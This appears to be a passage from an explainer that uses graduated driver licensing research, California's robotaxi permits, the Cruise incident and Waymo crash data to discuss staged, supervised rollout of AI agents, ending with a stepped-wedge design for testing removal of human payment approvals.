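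The reductions were smaller per licensed driver than per head of population in studies that reported both, so some of the benefit came from fewer 16-year-olds having a licence. Similarly, a developer that halved incidents by halving its number of users would prevent real harm, but would not show that each use had become safer.

In four of the programmes that Russell and colleagues describe, learners could shorten a stage by completing a driving course, even though an earlier review had found no evidence that formally trained drivers crash less. A company could make the same mistake if it let an AI agent skip supervised work because the agent's vendor had earned a certificate.

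### More fatal crashes at 18

*Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared fatal crashes across all 50 US states and Washington, DC, from 1986 to 2007. The table compares periods when a state restricted both night driving and passengers with periods when states had no graduated programme. The rates are per head of population and adjusted for other factors.

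| Drivers' age | Difference in fatal crash rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% lower | 35% lower to 16% lower |
| 17 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher |
| 18 | 12% higher | 1% higher to 23% higher |
| 19 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher |
| 16 to 19 combined | 3% lower | 8% lower to 3% higher |

Mother Jones' *16-Year-Olds Not As Dangerous As We Thought* (2011) reports that graduated licensing had been associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-olds and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds since the first programme began in 1996. The increase at 18 offset about 80% of the reduction at 16. An evaluation that stopped when drivers turned 17 would have left out the increase at 18.

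One explanation is that teenagers who aren't allowed to drive at night get less practice at it, so they have to learn after the restriction ends. The intermediate stage may therefore postpone some crashes instead of preventing them.

Another explanation is that more people wait until 18 to start driving. Most states applied their graduated rules only to new drivers under 18, so teenagers could avoid them by waiting, as *Timing of Driver's License Acquisition and Reasons for Delay Among Young People* points out. In California, the share of 16-year-olds with a licence fell from 27% in 1986 to 14% in 2007, according to the public radio station KBIA. Masten told the station that this left more novices on the road at 18.

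Suppose new drivers have a 10% chance of a crash in their first year and a 5% chance in their third, whatever their age. If 60% of teenagers start at 16 and the rest at 18, then 7% of 18-year-olds will crash. If half of the early starters wait until 18, the figure rises to 8.5%, even though nobody drives worse. Crashes at 16 would fall by half, which could make the programme look very successful.

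Later studies fit this explanation. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) found a high rate of injury crashes in the first year among people who got their licence at 18. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) covered 136,643 people aged 16 to 24 in Ohio. Those who got their licence at 18, who were therefore exempt from the graduated rules and compulsory training, had the highest crash rates soon afterwards. But people who wait may differ in other ways, such as how often they can borrow a car. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) is still developing a project on the causes.

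The increase at 18 could also be partly due to confounding. States that passed strict licensing laws may have differed from other states in their economies or policing, and no adjustment can remove every such difference. The confidence interval at 18 starts at only 1%, so even a small remaining bias could make a chance result look significant, whereas the reduction at 16 is much harder to explain this way.

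If delayed licensing is a large part of the answer, one remedy is to apply the stages to older beginners too. A similar problem arises in AI when users can avoid a restricted stage. If security teams dislike a developer's access rules and switch to an open-weight model, the developer may record fewer incidents while the total stays the same. Evaluators should count incidents among everyone the rules affect, including those who switched.

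### Can a narrower restriction work better?

Graduated rules in Australia usually apply to new drivers under 25, as Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018) explain in *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*. Teenagers there cannot avoid the rules by waiting until 18, which makes Australia a better place to study the restrictions themselves.

In July 2007, New South Wales banned first-year drivers from carrying two or more passengers under 21 between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Late-night crashes with several passengers had made up 2.8% of first-year drivers' crashes but 18.3% of the deaths. Moore and Morris linked licence and crash records for about 874,000 drivers and compared the change in these late-night crashes with the change in daytime crashes with several passengers. The state made four other changes in the same month, including a phone ban for new drivers,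 and the daytime comparison helps to separate their effects from that of the passenger restriction.

The late-night crashes fell by 57%, and the resulting deaths and hospital admissions by 58%. Crashes with several passengers also fell between 8 and 11 p.m., before the ban started each night. The reduction continued into drivers' second and third years, when the ban no longer applied to them. The ban didn't change how many people got licences, and there was no sign that it delayed the development of driving skills.

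Moore and Morris think the drivers mostly took fewer late-night trips with friends, and that this became a habit. They contrast this with US research, which found that reductions came mainly from fewer teenagers getting licences and ended when the restrictions did.

Kettlewell and Siminski found that requiring 50 hours of supervised practice in New South Wales reduced crashes. Raising the requirement to 120 hours, and the minimum learner period from six months to a year, made no measurable difference. Learners may have gained most of the benefit of supervision in the first 50 hours. Lengthening a stage can therefore add expense without making it more useful.

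For AI agents, these results favour restricting dangerous combinations of conditions before restricting everything. The furniture maker could let its agent pay regular suppliers on its own, but require a clerk's approval when a supplier's bank details are new and the amount is large. The company would still gather evidence about how the agent handles ordinary payments. But it should not expect the benefit to last after it removes the rule, because the lasting effect in New South Wales depended on teenagers' habits.

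### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for three stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver who can take over, then without one, and finally deploys them to the public. Robotaxis at the last stage are normally Level 4 on the SAE scale.

California rules approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each test stage for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Companies also need a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A robotaxi company must separately meet the California Public Utilities Commission's requirements (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026), which the new rules did not change.

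Fifty thousand miles is too few to show that a driverless car is safer than a human driver. The robotaxi company Waymo estimates that human-driven cars have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where it operates. At that rate, an average human has about an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A driverless car would need to drive about 800,000 miles without one before the 95% upper bound on its crash rate fell below the human rate. For serious-injury crashes, it would need about 14 million miles. The required 50,000 miles can reveal common faults, but most of the evidence about rare ones has to come from the safety case.

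### What did regulators know about the Cruise crash?

On 10 August 2023, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, as Fortune (2023) reported. Residents and city organisations had complained that the cars held up traffic and emergency crews. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Within weeks, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city after two incidents, including a collision with a fire truck.

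In early October, a car hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over the person. It then tried to pull over and drove 20 feet, at up to seven miles an hour, with the pedestrian underneath. The DMV said this may have caused further injuries.

Cruise met California DMV officials on 3 October. In its suspension order, the DMV wrote that the video shown at the meeting ended when the taxi first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose that the taxi then moved again. Officials learned about the second movement from another government agency, asked for the missing footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shared the full video, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*.

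On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, partly on the grounds that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise then took all its driverless cars off the road, including those in other states.

The second movement was particularly important for the decision because pulling over with a person underneath suggested a fault in how the software responded to a crash, and every Cruise car might have had the same fault. Another driver had caused the original collision, and a human in the taxi's place might also have failed to stop in time, so without the full footage the DMV could have treated the crash as bad luck.

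The DMV suspended the permits 11 days after it got the footage. It had lost ten days before getting the footage, and might have lost more if the other agency had not mentioned the second movement. A regulator could rely less on company reports by requiring companies to send the raw footage automatically after every injury. Aviation's height monitoring is similar, because ground stations check aircraft without relying on the airline. For AI agents, a bank or cloud provider could keep a copy of the action log that the deployer cannot edit.

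An advantage of having two regulators was that the DMV could stop paid driverless rides alone, because the rides needed permission from both. Any party can block an action in the same way under the intersection rule for agents. A disadvantage was that the commission had expanded the service shortly before the DMV tried to shrink it. Before one authority lets a company serve more customers, the company should have to show that the authority responsible for safety agrees.

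Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, location or speed, or the weather in which its cars operate, as CDLLife reports. A regulator can use these partial rollbacks while it investigates. They may also encourage companies to report faults, since a company that does so is less likely to lose its whole business. For this to work, the consequences of hiding a fault must be much worse for a company than those of reporting it.

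### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human-driven vehicles in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
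| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The human figures come from police reports and exclude freeways. Because some streets are more dangerous than others, Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for all injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

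Waymo employs the researchers behind the comparison, so readers have reason to check it. They have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and Waymo releases the data so others can repeat the calculations. The researchers could not adjust for the time of day, and they do not give a separate result for deaths because Waymo has not yet driven enough miles. The average human driver is also a fairly easy standard, since the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. But a study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, found that across 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model cars driven by people.

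Crash rates leave out some kinds of harm. The Verge Today (2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March. Companies rarely have to report such delays to the federal government, so these delays don't appear in Waymo's comparison. A city deciding whether to admit more robotaxis would also want to count them.

The results also combine many versions of the software. Based on the benchmark, a new version that was only as safe as an average human would have about two serious crashes in 10 million miles on average, and a 12% chance of having none. Waymo's long record is good evidence about its cars so far, but it can't replace tests of the next version.

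### Did the staged permits make the cars safer?

Waymo's comparison shows how its cars differ from human drivers, but to measure the permits' effect, researchers would need to know how safe the cars would have been without permits. Waymo might have tested just as carefully on its own, to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. Cruise went through the same permit stages and had a worse outcome.

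Comparing cities doesn't show whether California's permits made Waymo's cars safer. Of the five cities compared, San Francisco had the largest reduction in injury crashes (90%) and Los Angeles the smallest (65%), though both are under California's permits. Outside California, the reduction was 71% in Phoenix, 84% in Austin and 87% in Atlanta. Waymo can also use what it learned under California's rules to improve its cars everywhere, so the other cities don't show what would have happened without those rules.

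The safety record of driverless cars is also subject to survivorship bias, because Cruise's cars left the road while Waymo's continued to add miles. If regulators remove dangerous companies, the remaining ones will look safe even if the permits did not make any car safer. Removing those companies is a benefit, but evaluators can measure it only if they include the companies that failed.

### How could staggered adoption measure other rollouts?

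In a stepped-wedge trial, every group eventually gets the change, but researchers decide at random when each one does. Suppose 40 companies use the same payment agent. The vendor wants to know whether removing a clerk's approval for small payments leads to more wrong payments. It divides the companies at random into four groups of ten:

| Group | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
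| A | Clerk | No clerk | No clerk | No clerk | No clerk |
| B | Clerk | Clerk | No clerk | No clerk | No clerk |
| C | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk | No clerk | No clerk |
| D | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk | No clerk |

The vendor counts wrong payments in every group each month. Suppose that in March it installs a better model everywhere and removes the clerk from group B. Group B has 18 wrong payments per 10,000 that month, while groups C and D, which still have clerks, have 12. Removing the clerk has therefore increased wrong payments by 50%. Comparing group B before and after the change would have hidden this, because its rate was 20 in February.

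A simple model for the full set of results is:

wrong payments in group i in month t = aᵢ + bₜ + θXᵢₜ

Here aᵢ accounts for lasting differences between the groups, bₜ for changes that affect everyone in a given month, and Xᵢₜ is 1 once group i has lost its clerk and 0 before. θ is the effect of removing the clerk.

This example measures the effect of moving to the next stage. To test whether staging itself helps, researchers would have to introduce the stages at different times for different groups. An insurer could require a three-month supervised period for new agents at one random group of hospitals at a time, then compare incidents there with incidents at hospitals that don't yet have the requirement. US states also introduced graduated licensing at different times, between 1996 and 2011 according to NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011). But the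 states chose their own dates, so early adopters may have differed from late ones.

Even with random timing, the estimate can still be biased, because the simple model assumes that the effect stays the same after a group switches. Suppose removing the clerk adds two wrong payments per 10,000 in the first month and six in the second, as fraudsters notice. In April, group C's rate rises by two in its first month without clerks, while group B's rises by four in its second. If the vendor uses B as the comparison for C, removing the clerk appears to prevent two wrong payments per 10,000. It should compare C only with D, which still has clerks in April. By May, no group has clerks, so the vendor can no longer make this kind of comparison.

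People may also react before their group's date. Russell and colleagues note that licensing often surged just before a graduated programme began, then dropped. Hospitals could likewise rush new agents into use before the supervised period becomes compulsory. The insurer could announce each group's date at short notice, or exclude the months around the change from the comparison.

Groups can also affect one another. If group A finds a fault and the vendor fixes it for everyone, later groups will have fewer wrong payments than they would have had alone. This helps customers but makes the effect harder to measure, so the vendor should record when it made each fix. Since failures can cluster by company, it should also treat its sample as 40 companies rather than millions of payments.

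Finally, the vendor needs to decide in advance how many wrong payments would make it stop. If it stops after group B because losses are high, it may overestimate the harm, since an unlucky month is more likely to trigger the limit. It is reasonable to accept this error because stopping lets the other 20 companies keep their clerks.
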